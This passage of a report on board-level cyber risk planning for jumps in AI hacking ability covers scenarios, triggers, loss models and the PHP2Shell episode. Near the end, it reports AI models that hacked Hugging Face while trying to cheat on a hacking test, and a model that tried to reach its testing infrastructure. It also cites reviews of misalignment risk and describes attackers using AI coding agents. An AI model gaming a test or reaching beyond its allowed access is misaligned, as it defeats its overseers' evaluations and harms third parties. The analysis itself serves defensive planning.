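The planners could also set an impact tolerance. Suppose that a tenth of the pallets are hospital supplies and that hospitals keep two days' stock, so the board decides that hospital deliveries must never stop for more than two days. Working on paper, staff can send out 5,000 pallets a day, which is more than enough to cover the hospitals' 2,000. But they need to know which pallets those are, and that list is on the servers the attackers have wiped. Saving a copy offline every night would cost almost nothing. The earlier methods would probably have missed this gap, because neither a score nor a loss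 curve requires anyone to think through an outage day by day.

A reverse stress test starts with the same company's failure and works back to what could cause it. The company fails if it goes 25 days without normal trade. Restoring the dispatch system takes four days, which leaves 21 for the depots, and one crew can rebuild only ten depots in that time. The company would therefore fail after any event that wiped all its systems and left it with a single crew, whether the cause was AI or a disgruntled administrator. This is perhaps the best argument available to planners who dislike probabilities, because the weakness exists however likely a jump is.

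### What experiments show about scenarios and judgment

By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000 said they used scenario planning, but hardly anyone had tested whether it improves judgment. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found three experiments in the literature, all on students. Derbyshire and colleagues count 23 ways of building scenarios, most of them untested.

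The evidence is mixed on the usual claim that scenarios cure overconfidence. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, asked MBA students for ranges around their forecasts of figures such as profit margin or market share. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. The experiment had no control group, however, so the students might have widened their ranges after any long discussion. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 people one scenario, two or, as a control, none, then asked for forecasts covering the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and reading two did not reduce the effect.

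Schoemaker's students worked on issues they had chosen themselves, while Kuhn and Sniezek's read short descriptions of changes in quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago. A board that only reads management's scenarios may be closer to Kuhn and Sniezek's students, and could leave the meeting more certain than before.

Phadnis and colleagues studied people much more like directors. They ran three one-day workshops at US transport agencies, where chief executives, transport managers and government planners judged real investments in roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. Each expert spent the morning discussing one scenario in a group and heard about the others after lunch. The experts gave their opinions before the exercise, after the first scenario and after all of them.

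In the second workshop, 69% of judgments changed, but average confidence barely did, going from 0.811 to 0.814. The direction of the changes depended on which scenario an expert had studied. After the morning session, 39 of the 62 changed judgments about investments that suited the expert's scenario had become more favourable, and 48 of the 70 about investments that the scenario made wasteful had become less favourable. Directors who see only one scenario are therefore likely to lean towards whatever it favours, and management usually chooses which one they see.

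The third workshop has the most useful result for a risk register. Its 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, from committing to specific projects to setting aside money and deciding later. They chose the least flexible option 65% of the time before the exercise and 50% afterwards, while the share for a more flexible one rose from 12% to 23%. For the logistics company, a second crew that can rebuild anything is a more flexible choice than a tool that blocks one kind of attack. None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed every expert's opinion. The experts were also not accountable for the results.

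Scenarios may also reduce framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. A director might approve a plan that "saves nine depots out of twelve" and reject one that "loses three". *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), an experiment with 252 graduate management students, found that scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. The evidence on decision quality is weaker because, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the students rated their own decisions. In another laboratory study, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players of a business simulation were more willing to abandon a strategy that had stopped working after analysing several scenarios, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing.

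### How a detailed story raises the odds

Scenarios can also make an event seem more likely, even when the board gives it no probability. Suppose a director puts the chance of a serious intrusion this year at 5%. A colleague then asks separately about a stolen password (3%), a flaw in old software (3%), a break-in through a supplier (4%) and a dishonest employee (2%). The director's answers add up to 12%, although the list only breaks down the same event. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. Each specific route is easy to picture, so it seems more likely than it did as part of a vague whole.

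The psychologist Philip Tetlock found the same thing on a larger scale when he tested political experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had them imagine various ways Canada might break up or stay together. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards the totals averaged 158%, as the economist Bryan Caplan recounts in *Mind Wide Open*. The experts had also raised their odds for events that never happened.

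Open-minded experts, who were the better forecasters in the rest of Tetlock's research, were more prone to this bias than dogmatic ones. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect was also stronger when a scenario involved change and when it had more detail. LeCompte describes the evidence that accuracy fell as limited. Even so, scenarios of a jump in AI capability are especially likely to trigger the bias, because they involve sudden change and come from specialists, who tend to supply plenty of technical detail.

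The ESRB's statement that its scenarios imply no likelihood may therefore not stop readers from inferring one. A director who reads two pages about a hostile state breaking into the payment system will probably think such an attack more likely, and may vote for more money without stating a probability.

If directors treat a 4% risk as zero, a vivid story that inflates their estimate might bring it closer to the truth. Schoemaker argues that scenarios work this way, using one bias to counteract another. But the two biases may not be the same size. As a precaution, directors can write down their estimates before they hear the scenarios, compare them with their estimates afterwards, and check that the probabilities of the separate scenarios do not add up to more than the overall risk.

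### Choosing which scenarios to pay for

Tetlock and colleagues raise the most serious difficulty for planners who reject probabilities. They agree that society should plan much more for disasters, but this gets expensive quickly, and nobody can prepare for every threat. Whoever sets priorities relies on some judgment, even if unspoken, of how likely each threat is. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done differently in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. If the president would have done a great deal differently, the probability mattered. They also worry that without any judgment of likelihood, whoever tells the most frightening story gets a veto.

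A board can choose cheap, robust measures without forecasting AI progress or giving a jump a probability. In the transport workshops, experts looked for robust investments, which were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none. The offline list of hospital orders easily meets that standard, as does replacing the old warehouse software, which helps in all three cases.

It is harder to decide whether a second crew is worth the money. Suppose it costs $1 million a year. In "hit together", it would cut recovery from 28 days to 16 and save $48 million. In "hit alone", it would work beside the hired crews, cut recovery from 12 days to 10, and save $8 million.

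The planners can instead calculate how likely a jump would have to be for the crew to pay for itself. They use the security team's earlier estimates of 0.04 serious intrusions a year without a jump and 0.16 with one, and the same figures for the software supplier. "Hit together" means a year in which both the company and the supplier suffer an intrusion, and "hit alone" means a year in which only the company does.

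| | No jump | After a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "hit alone" | 3.84% | 13.44% |
| Chance of "hit together" | 0.16% | 2.56% |
| Average saving from a second crew | $0.4 million | $2.3 million |

The crew saves more than it costs only in a year with a jump. It breaks even if the chance of a jump is about 32%. Directors no longer have to choose between 5% and 10%, since both are well below that threshold and lead to the same decision. They only have to decide whether the chance is above or below it.

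These figures are rough. They may overstate the chance that both companies are hit together, because two intrusions in the same year may be months apart, or understate it, because a single flaw could hit both at once. The method still depends on the security team's estimates of intrusions.

The calculation also counts the loss in "hit together" as $112 million, although the company would have gone under on day 25. If its failure would cost the owners $500 million, the second crew would just about pay for itself even with no chance of a jump. The case for refusing to give probabilities is strongest here, because almost any believable probability leads to the same decision when a scenario would end the company and the remedy is fairly cheap. The board does need an estimate, however rough, when the company would survive and the remedy is expensive.

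If the directors think the chance of a jump is well below one in three, and that the company could survive it by raising emergency funds, they might reasonably choose not to pay for a second crew this year. They could agree now to hire a second crew as soon as a jump occurs, but finding and training it would take months, and the company would have only one crew until then.

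## Agreeing triggers in advance instead of waiting for the next review

A simple example of the trigger approach is an agreement to hire a second crew as soon as a jump occurs. People who favour triggers worry less about the score in the register than about how long ago someone checked it.

The logistics company's figures support agreeing triggers in advance. If its directors disagree about whether the chance of a jump is 5% or 15%, the blended estimate of serious intrusions ranges only from 0.046 to 0.058 a year. If a jump happens and nobody updates the row, the real figure is 0.16. The missed update makes the estimate wrong by a factor of about three, compared with about a tenth for the directors' disagreement.

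### How far AI can move between meetings

A board that reviews its register every March would have waited about eleven months after the Mythos announcement of 7 April 2026 for its next review. A board with a quarterly review in June would have waited two months. If a jump is equally likely on any date, the average wait is half the interval between reviews, or six months for an annual review and six weeks for a quarterly one.

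Figures on how often boards re-rate their cyber or AI risks are scarce. The American directors' association counts how many boards routinely discuss AI, but doesn't separate those that re-rate the risk each quarter from those that only hear an update. Advice is easier to find. Three weeks before the Mythos announcement, Nelson (2026), in *Five AI risk signals boards can't afford to miss*, warned directors that AI capability was advancing too fast for most oversight schedules. She recommended quarterly reporting on incidents, near misses, material model changes and high-risk uses. Most of those items concern a company's own AI, so a board could follow the advice and still hear nothing about criminals' use of AI.

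In *Board and management briefing*, Bloch, Guyot and colleagues at the Australian law firm Allens want directors to ask how often management will update them and how they will know if the risk profile changes. A fixed review schedule answers only the first question.

Even without a jump, AI improves between reviews. One measure of this is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert. Between reviews, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(months between reviews ÷ doubling time in months). The table uses doubling times of 4.7 and 8 months, both within the range researchers have estimated for hacking tasks.

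| Time between reviews | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3 months | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 2.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 12 months | 5.9-fold | 2.8-fold |

These factors measure task length, not risk, so a model that handles tasks 5.9 times as long does not cause 5.9 times as many break-ins. At a well-monitored company, it may cause hardly any more. At a weakly defended company, modest growth could matter a lot if it lets models handle tasks as long as a whole attack. AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack on its simulated corporate network. A model with a five-hour horizon in March would reach about 29 hours by the following March at the faster rate, but only 14 at the slower one.

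### The parts of a trigger

A usable trigger specifies what to measure, the level that matters, who watches it, what happens when it reaches that level, and who can order that response without asking anyone else. Boards tend to forget the last part, and without it, reaching the level leads only to a meeting.

The logistics company might agree on these four:

| Indicator | Threshold | Who watches | Action | Who has authority |
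|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests of AI hacking ability | A model clearly beats what the trend implied | Head of security, monthly | Re-estimate attempts and success rates within 14 days and send directors the result | Chief risk officer |
| Models that anyone can download | One matches the model that set off the first trigger | Head of security, monthly | Order the controls that the board has already chosen | Chief executive, up to an agreed sum |
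| Time from a published fix to the first attack on the flaw | Under 24 hours, for software the company runs | Security duty manager, daily | Install the fix at one depot the same day, then at the rest | Head of IT |
| An AI service used for defence | The provider suspends access | Head of IT | Switch to the fallback supplier or the manual process | Head of IT |

The last row comes from June 2026, when Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for nearly three weeks. Triggers of the third kind are already common in security work. Under the August guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and the country's directors' institute, companies should fix a flaw within a set time once it exceeds a defined risk threshold.

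All four indicators come from outside the company because serious attempts on one company are too rare for its own incident log to show a jump quickly. The company's team expects 0.4 serious attempts a year now and 0.8 after a jump. A trigger that went off at any serious attempt would do so in 33% of ordinary years and 55% of years after a jump, so it would be a poor sign that a jump had happened.

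### What Australian regulators heard

The fullest official account of making decisions early comes from Australia's two main financial regulators, APRA, which supervises banks and insurers, and ASIC, which regulates companies and markets. After the Mythos announcement, APRA wrote to industry on 30 April and ASIC did so on 8 May. In June and July they held nine roundtables with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations, from large banks to mortgage brokers and their technology suppliers.

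According to APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), participants had seen boards engage more with the threat, and for many, Anthropic's post about Mythos had made it clear. They said weak escalation triggers or unclear delegation could do as much damage as weak technical controls, since a fast attack leaves little time to pass a decision upwards. They wanted boards to settle, before a crisis, matters such as risk appetite, who may escalate, reliance on suppliers and the order of recovery.

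The paper turns this into questions about whether the board has already made the key decisions on escalation, shutdown, recovery and communications, and whether the company has tested them under pressure. If people would debate a key decision for the first time during an incident, the company should treat that as a "priority gap". As evidence of preparation, the regulators suggest crisis exercises and proof that frontier AI has influenced risk appetite or investment.

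A shutdown rule is one example of such a decision. Suppose the logistics company's night manager sees signs of an intruder and could switch off the central dispatch system for a day. Staff would work on paper, and the company would earn $1.25 million that day instead of $5 million, a loss of $3.75 million. A full attack on the company alone would cost about $48 million. If switching off would stop the attack completely, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a real attack is above 3.75 ÷ 48, or about 8%. Few night managers would dare to switch off dispatch for twelve depots on an 8% chance of an attack unless the board had told them to.

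The roundtables are weaker evidence of what companies have done, because the participants were talking in front of their own regulators and the paper gives no count of how many had agreed any triggers. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI* recommends a "pre-decision exercise" covering escalation, shutdown, recovery and communications, with the results recorded as board-approved guardrails. The law firm could presumably earn fees from helping with it, but the exercise costs little and a company could run one in an afternoon.

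Most of these triggers would go off during an attack, so they help a company respond but would not prompt it to re-rate a risk because AI had improved. AICD's *Government bodies and regulators sound warnings on developments in Artificial Intelligence* describes APRA's separate expectation of "clearly defined triggers" as concerning a firm's own AI systems when they stop working as expected. A board could therefore satisfy both regulators without a trigger for a capability jump.

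### Buying a control before or after the jump

Suppose the logistics company's security team proposes dividing the network into sealed zones, so that an intruder in one depot cannot reach the others. The zones would take nine months to install, cost $3 million a year and halve the number of serious intrusions. Should the board buy them now or wait for a trigger?

On expected loss, using the figures from the company's loss model, the steps are:

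1. Without a jump, the company expects to lose $2.33 million a year. Halving the intrusions saves $1.17 million.
2. After a jump, it expects to lose $9.33 million a year. Halving the intrusions saves $4.67 million.
3. If the chance of a jump is *p*, the average saving is 1.17 + 3.50*p* million dollars.
4. That equals the $3 million cost when *p* is 1.83 ÷ 3.50, or about 52%.

At the team's estimate of 10%, the control would save about $1.5 million a year, half of what it costs, so on these figures the board should wait.

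Waiting would also leave the company exposed for nine months after a jump while the team did the work. Choosing a supplier, agreeing a contract and designing the zones in advance could shorten this to one month. After a jump, the control saves $4.67 million a year and costs $3 million, a net gain of $1.67 million. Having it eight months sooner is worth 8/12 of that, or $1.11 million. Because the chance of a jump is 10%, the preparation is worth at most about $0.11 million a year.

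The same method gives a value for the trigger. Compared with an annual review, a trigger starts the work six months earlier on average, which is worth about $0.83 million if a jump happens, or $83,000 a year at a 10% annual chance of a jump. Compared with a quarterly review, it is worth only about $21,000 a year, which is more than enough to pay someone to read AISI's publications once a month but not enough for a new monitoring team. For a slow control like this one, moving from annual to quarterly reviews gets a company most of the benefit. A trigger is more useful for actions that take a day, because the average six-week wait for a quarterly review is then nearly all of the exposure.

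All of this assumes that criminals have the new ability on the day of the jump, which they probably did not in 2026. Work begun on 7 April would have finished in early January 2027, around the time that boards should expect criminals to have models like Mythos Preview. Work begun at a review in March 2027 would finish that December. If criminals get the ability later, fast installation is less valuable because slow work may still finish in time, but starting promptly is no less valuable.

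A board would need a different reason to spend more, such as believing that a jump is much more likely than 10%, or fearing a loss that the company could not survive, which the $58 million average does not show.

Suppose, as in the "hit together" scenario, that the company fails if an intrusion hits it and its main software supplier in the same year, and that failure would cost the owners $500 million. After a jump, the chance of such a failure is 2.56% a year, and the control would halve it. If we count the extra $442 million lost in each failure, the control saves about $1.5 million a year without a jump and $10.3 million after one. It then pays for itself if the chance of a jump is above about 17%, instead of 52%. The preparation that cuts installation to one month is worth up to $0.5 million a year. A board that put the chance of a jump at 10% would still wait to buy the control, though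 it would probably prepare, and a board that put it at 20% would buy the control.

### Developers' thresholds and the EU's forecasts

AI developers also agree triggers in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in 2025, sets "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly uses "critical capability levels".

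Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, they sort risks into tiers and also forecast when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions.

A company board could copy this by asking the head of security when each trigger is likely to go off and comparing the answer with how long the action takes. If the head of security expects a downloadable Mythos-class model within six months and the network work takes nine, a board that waits for the model to appear before starting the work would finish it nine months after the model's release.

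Developers' thresholds also have limits as indicators for other companies. A developer can hold back its own model if it crosses a threshold, but a retailer learns of the crossing only if the developer announces it. Even experts can struggle to tell whether a model has crossed. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, had access to extensive non-public data when it examined Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. It published the review in November, almost four months after that date. A company's own thresholds should be simple enough for a director to check from a public document in a few minutes.

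### A low rating with an expiry date

A second METR review shows how a rating can be reasonable when made and wrong soon afterwards. Anthropic's August 2026 report gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, where a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

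The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had used similar reasoning before. In October 2025, it gave the "limited capabilities" of Claude Opus 4 as one reason for accepting a low rating. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* later found Anthropic's argument for a "very low" risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would automate research inadequate, but METR accepted the rating because evidence that arrived afterwards had shown that the model was not capable enough.

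A risk rating that depends on limited capability stops being valid when capability rises. Anthropic's rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

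Ratings in an ordinary company's register have the same weakness, which is easy to expose if each owner writes the reason beside the rating. After a jump in AI hacking ability, "Low because few criminals can get through our old warehouse software" would no longer hold, but "Tolerable because we keep backups offline and have tested restoring them" mostly would. Before the next jump, a risk manager could search the register for reasons of the first kind and know within an hour which risks to re-rate.

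Even if no trigger goes off, a year looks too long to keep a rating that depends on what attackers cannot yet do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on risk even over a period of months. She is writing about people losing control of AI, a risk that has no settled methods of measurement. A company's cyber risk is easier to judge, but the Five Eyes intelligence agencies expected a materially worse threat environment in months rather than years, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

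### False alarms, test ceilings and moved thresholds

Triggers will sometimes give false alarms. Suppose the company's first trigger, based on public tests, goes off in 90% of years with a jump and 20% of years without one. If the chance of a jump is 10% each year, then over 100 years the trigger would on average go off in 9 of the 10 years with a jump and 18 of the 90 without one, so two in three alarms would be false.

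That is too weak a basis for buying the $3 million control, which is worthwhile only if the chance of a jump is at least 52%, but it justifies spending a few days re-estimating intrusions. If a second, independent signal with the same accuracy also goes off, the count falls to about 8 true alarms and 4 false ones, and the chance of a jump rises to 69%. A board can therefore attach small actions to one signal and expensive ones to two, as the logistics company does by waiting for a downloadable model before it orders controls. Independent signals are rare, though, and ten news stories about one announcement count as only one.

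Tests can also become too easy to measure further progress. By June 2026, METR was using 38 of its hardest software tasks to put a quick upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do. METR (2026) could not find that limit without more hard tasks, though the results were consistent with progress roughly on trend. AISI's simulated networks pose a similar problem for triggers. A later version of Mythos Preview finished both networks in some attempts, so a trigger based on a model's first success has already gone off and can't go off again.

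Boards can partly address this by preferring measurements without a ceiling, such as the cost of a successful attack or the time from a published fix to a working attack. They should also choose a new trigger whenever one is met. An evaluator's announcement that its tests can no longer establish an upper limit on a model's abilities should count as a trigger too.

The hardest problem to fix is that people move thresholds as they approach them. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automating AI research and for helping to develop novel biological and chemical weapons. Updating a threshold does not necessarily loosen it, and early definitions are often poor. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a clearer complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin, who objected that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned unilateral commitments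 to slow down or stop if the company could not provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Both positions have some merit for a company board. A threshold written in 2025, before anyone had seen a model like Mythos Preview, might well have been silly by mid-2026, and obeying it could have wasted millions. But management usually asks for flexibility when a trigger is about to cost money. The logistics company could let managers propose changes at any time, but require the full board to approve them and bar changes to any trigger that has already gone off. Internal audit, which has no budget at stake, could decide whether a trigger has gone off.

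## Treating the jump as ordinary cyber risk

Unlike scoring, loss modelling, scenarios and triggers, the fifth approach does not treat the jump separately. The company changes its existing rating for intrusions only when its incidents or losses change. Directors can take this view and still believe everything Anthropic wrote about Mythos Preview if they think that a jump calls for the same defences as before and that new AI abilities take a good while to cause losses at companies like theirs.

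### The case for leaving the register alone

An intruder who uses AI to find a flaw still has to get past updates, passwords, separated networks and monitoring, and the victim still recovers from backups. The British ministers' letter of April took this view. The Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute took a similar one in a September 2026 paper, arguing that AI raises the speed and intensity of attacks but leaves the foundations of cyber resilience unchanged.

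Criminals can also succeed without new flaws. eSecurity Planet's *WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed* describes a group that broke into WordPress websites in bulk and resold the access. Its toolkit covered 27 flaws, all already known. The group had the most success with a flaw in the Breeze caching plug-in, which it tried on more than 45,000 sites. Site owners who kept their plug-ins up to date faced little risk from this group.

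Another argument is that the announcements come from the seller, so directors should not mistake them for neutral risk assessments. Control Risks, a consultancy with a partner who co-wrote the American directors' guidance, warns boards against "Mythos panic". It wants them to consider separately what the model can do, how security vendors are responding, and what Anthropic gained by announcing it as it did. Anthropic came across as powerful enough to frighten the market and responsible enough to hold its product back, and the famous partners and large usage credits made joining in look prudent.

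Re-rating the risk after each announcement also takes up board time. Anthropic and OpenAI announced at least five models with notable hacking ability between April and October 2026. If the invented logistics company's board meets for 12 hours a year and spends 45 minutes on each of five announcements, it uses 3.75 hours, nearly a third of its time. Some of those discussions would be wasted. For example, Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in hacking tests, according to the research group Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

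Control Risks calls for "calm acceleration", in which the board asks whether patching, software development and supplier checks still work when flaws arrive faster than staff can deal with them. It expects Project Glasswing to help mainstream, vendor-supported software most, and to leave behind old systems, industrial controls and firmware. So a board may have to reorder its spending even if it keeps its intrusion rating unchanged. At the logistics company, replacing the old warehouse software would become a higher priority.

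The complaint about sellers has weakened since the spring. Control Risks called Anthropic's claims "largely self-reported", but AISI has since tested Mythos Preview. Epoch AI has also combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and concluded that the model was clearly a large advance in exploit development, the work of turning a known weakness into an attack. The argument from the defences has held up better. A board can use it to decide what to buy, but it gives little guidance on how much.

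### More flaws on record

Epoch AI found that the number of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

Suppose the logistics company's IT team used to receive 10 urgent fixes a month and can install 20. If its workload rose in line with Epoch AI's count, it would receive 24 in April and 36 in May, and end May with 20 waiting, which is a month's work. The real increase would probably be smaller, since the company uses only some of those organisations' products and one update often fixes several flaws. But even a company with the right defences can fall behind if fixes arrive faster than it can install them.

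These counts mostly record flaws that defenders found, not harm, and fixing those flaws leaves fewer for criminals to exploit. The counts may not reflect a leap in AI's ability to find flaws either. Epoch AI points out that Project Glasswing probably brought a surge in spending, so companies may have searched much harder, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased.

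The sceptics' best evidence comes from curl, a software library that programs use to transfer data over the internet. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

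That result could mean that Mythos Preview is little better than its predecessors at finding flaws, or that curl had few left to find. The two explanations have different consequences for a board, but either is good news for companies whose software gets the same care. The result is very weak evidence about the logistics company's warehouse software, which has probably never had an audit like curl's.

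Epoch AI says the model raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are serious, partly because it can prove a flaw is real by writing an attack that exploits it. This saves defenders a lot of checking, and it would save criminals with a similar model the same time.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The first big public test of whether a jump in AI capability would quickly lead to losses came on 21 October, when the PHP Foundation released fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a server.

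The history of several PHP bugs supports the view that the change in cyber risk is structural. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed these worrying bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 another team, at the security firm Calif, used AI to help build working attacks. A risk owner who rated the risk low in 2024 because nobody could exploit the bugs would have been right for two years and then badly wrong, even though the software had not changed.

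Later events support the other side. Attackers tried to exploit the flaw almost at once, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fix. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by the next day. Yet officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed. The vice-president of the BSI, Germany's cyber agency, said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster.

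The numbers that circulated over the following fortnight measured quite different things.

| What someone counted | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts seen by Cloudflare by 22 October | Millions | Interest from attackers |
| Requests recorded by a Delft research lab by 26 October | More than 50,000, from over 600 addresses | Interest from attackers |
| Successful attacks on one researcher's decoy servers | 35 | Whether the attack can work, on servers set up to make it easy |
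| Successful attacks seen by the security firm GreyNoise by 29 October | At least 6 | Attacks that worked |
| Firewalls broken into, according to the security firm Dream | 24 | Harm, as reported by one company |
| Servers without the update two weeks later | Nearly 30 million | Remaining exposure |

The Delft and decoy figures come from SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The next two come from Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026), and the last comes from Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Kaspersky and several of the other firms that supplied figures sell security software.

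In one widely reported break-in, Palo Alto Networks' research team said that attackers had used the PHP flaws to get into a European government agency and had reached password hashes within two hours. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that the team then withdrew the claim because it could not confirm that the attackers got in through those flaws, although the break-in itself was real. A board that had added it to a tally of PHP losses would have had to remove it two days later.

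The logistics company's third trigger, an attack within 24 hours of a published fix, would have gone off before the fix existed. Its response, installing the update at one depot the same day, would have been sensible and cheap. But the trigger counts attempted attacks. To re-rate the risk of a loss, the board should count successful ones, few of which became public in the first week.

Much of the early disruption came from precautions. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, and the UK government took down 32, mostly so that staff could install the fix, according to *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026).

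Suppose the logistics company's booking website runs on PHP and a day offline costs $200,000. A full attack on the company alone would cost about $48 million, so taking the site offline for a day is worthwhile if it prevents at least a 0.4% chance of such an attack. Public reports add up to about 30 successful attacks, against nearly 30 million servers still open two weeks later, or one in a million. If the true number were a thousand times higher, the chance would be 0.1%, still too low to justify closing. In hindsight, the company should have stayed online while it patched. But on 21 October, a director who knew that national agencies expected fast attacks could reasonably have put the chance at 1% and closed the site. The number of victims may also be low partly because others did close.

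Whittaker had expected a wave of mass hacking and gives two reasons why it didn't come. The researchers and the foundation spent months getting fixes to the biggest web hosts before publishing, and the flaws stayed mostly secret until then. The flaws were also hard to exploit, which was luck. The early fixes and the secrecy were ordinary security practice working well, as the fifth approach predicts.

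Some of that luck may run out. SC Media UK reports that the security firm Trail of Bits has an unreleased attack, which its chief executive says works against standard production servers. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that opened a similar route. By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or mass hysteria. So far this looks more like a near miss, with a long tail of unpatched servers.

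### Break-ins that did happen

AI has already helped criminals break into real companies, mostly through flaws that had a fix. In April, The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) described a server that an attacker had left publicly accessible. Its logs showed that the attacker had used the AI coding agent Claude Code to help run an automated operation that scanned millions of targets for React2Shell, a web software flaw already known in 2025, and confirmed more than 900 successful attacks.

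That is a success rate of less than one in a thousand. The attacker saved money by using AI to automate the scanning, the scoring of hits and the theft of passwords, so even a tiny success rate gave more than 900 victims to choose from. In the logistics company's loss model, the number of attempts rose while the chance of success stayed low. For a company that had installed the fix, the attacker's chance of success stayed near zero. This is measured harm that involves AI, and it still supports the ordinary-risk view fairly well.

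The campaign that Dream reported in October is harder to dismiss. The attacker, whom Dream believes to be Chinese, began with about 19,000 firewalls visible on the internet and narrowed them by country and software version to 240. It broke into 24, most of them on 23 and 24 October, two to three days after the fix came out. At 22 of them it only left a way back in, and it concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream found traces of Claude Code and of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi.

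The logistics company's team assumes the same one-in-ten success rate for serious attempts today, although the attacker had already excluded the firewalls its tools could not handle. The timing should worry a board more than the rate, because a company that patches its firewalls monthly would have been too late. Dream's account is a single security company's reading of recovered logs, and the US cyber agency CISA declined to comment on it.

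The intrusion that fits a risk register least well was carried out by AI models with no criminal behind them. On 21 July OpenAI reported that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that the models had to exploit at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems. The article also mentions a milder case at AISI, where a model given an impossible task tried to reach the testing infrastructure and set off a security alert.

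The Hugging Face case partly fills a gap in the test evidence, because AISI's simulated networks were undefended and Hugging Face was a real company. But the models in that case ran with their safeguards disabled and were not available to criminals, and one accident is not enough to estimate how often such intrusions happen. For most companies, a small practical step is to list any AI developer with access to their systems as a possible source of unintended intrusions.

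### Why a quiet year may not last

People who see a structural change can accept nearly all of this record. They argue that losses stayed low in 2026 because few attackers had the best models, and that this is ending. In July, Epoch AI expected that the strongest models had mainly helped security, probably because access to them was restricted. It expected many more real attacks at least as sophisticated as the one on Hugging Face if similar abilities became widely available.

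The European Systemic Risk Board stresses that defenders have lost time, and Aldasoro and colleagues add that the medium-term outcome depends on who can get the most advanced tools, how much computing power they have to run them, and what they stand to gain. A criminal group that can rent a model cheaply needs only one way in, while the logistics company has to keep up with fixes for every system it runs.

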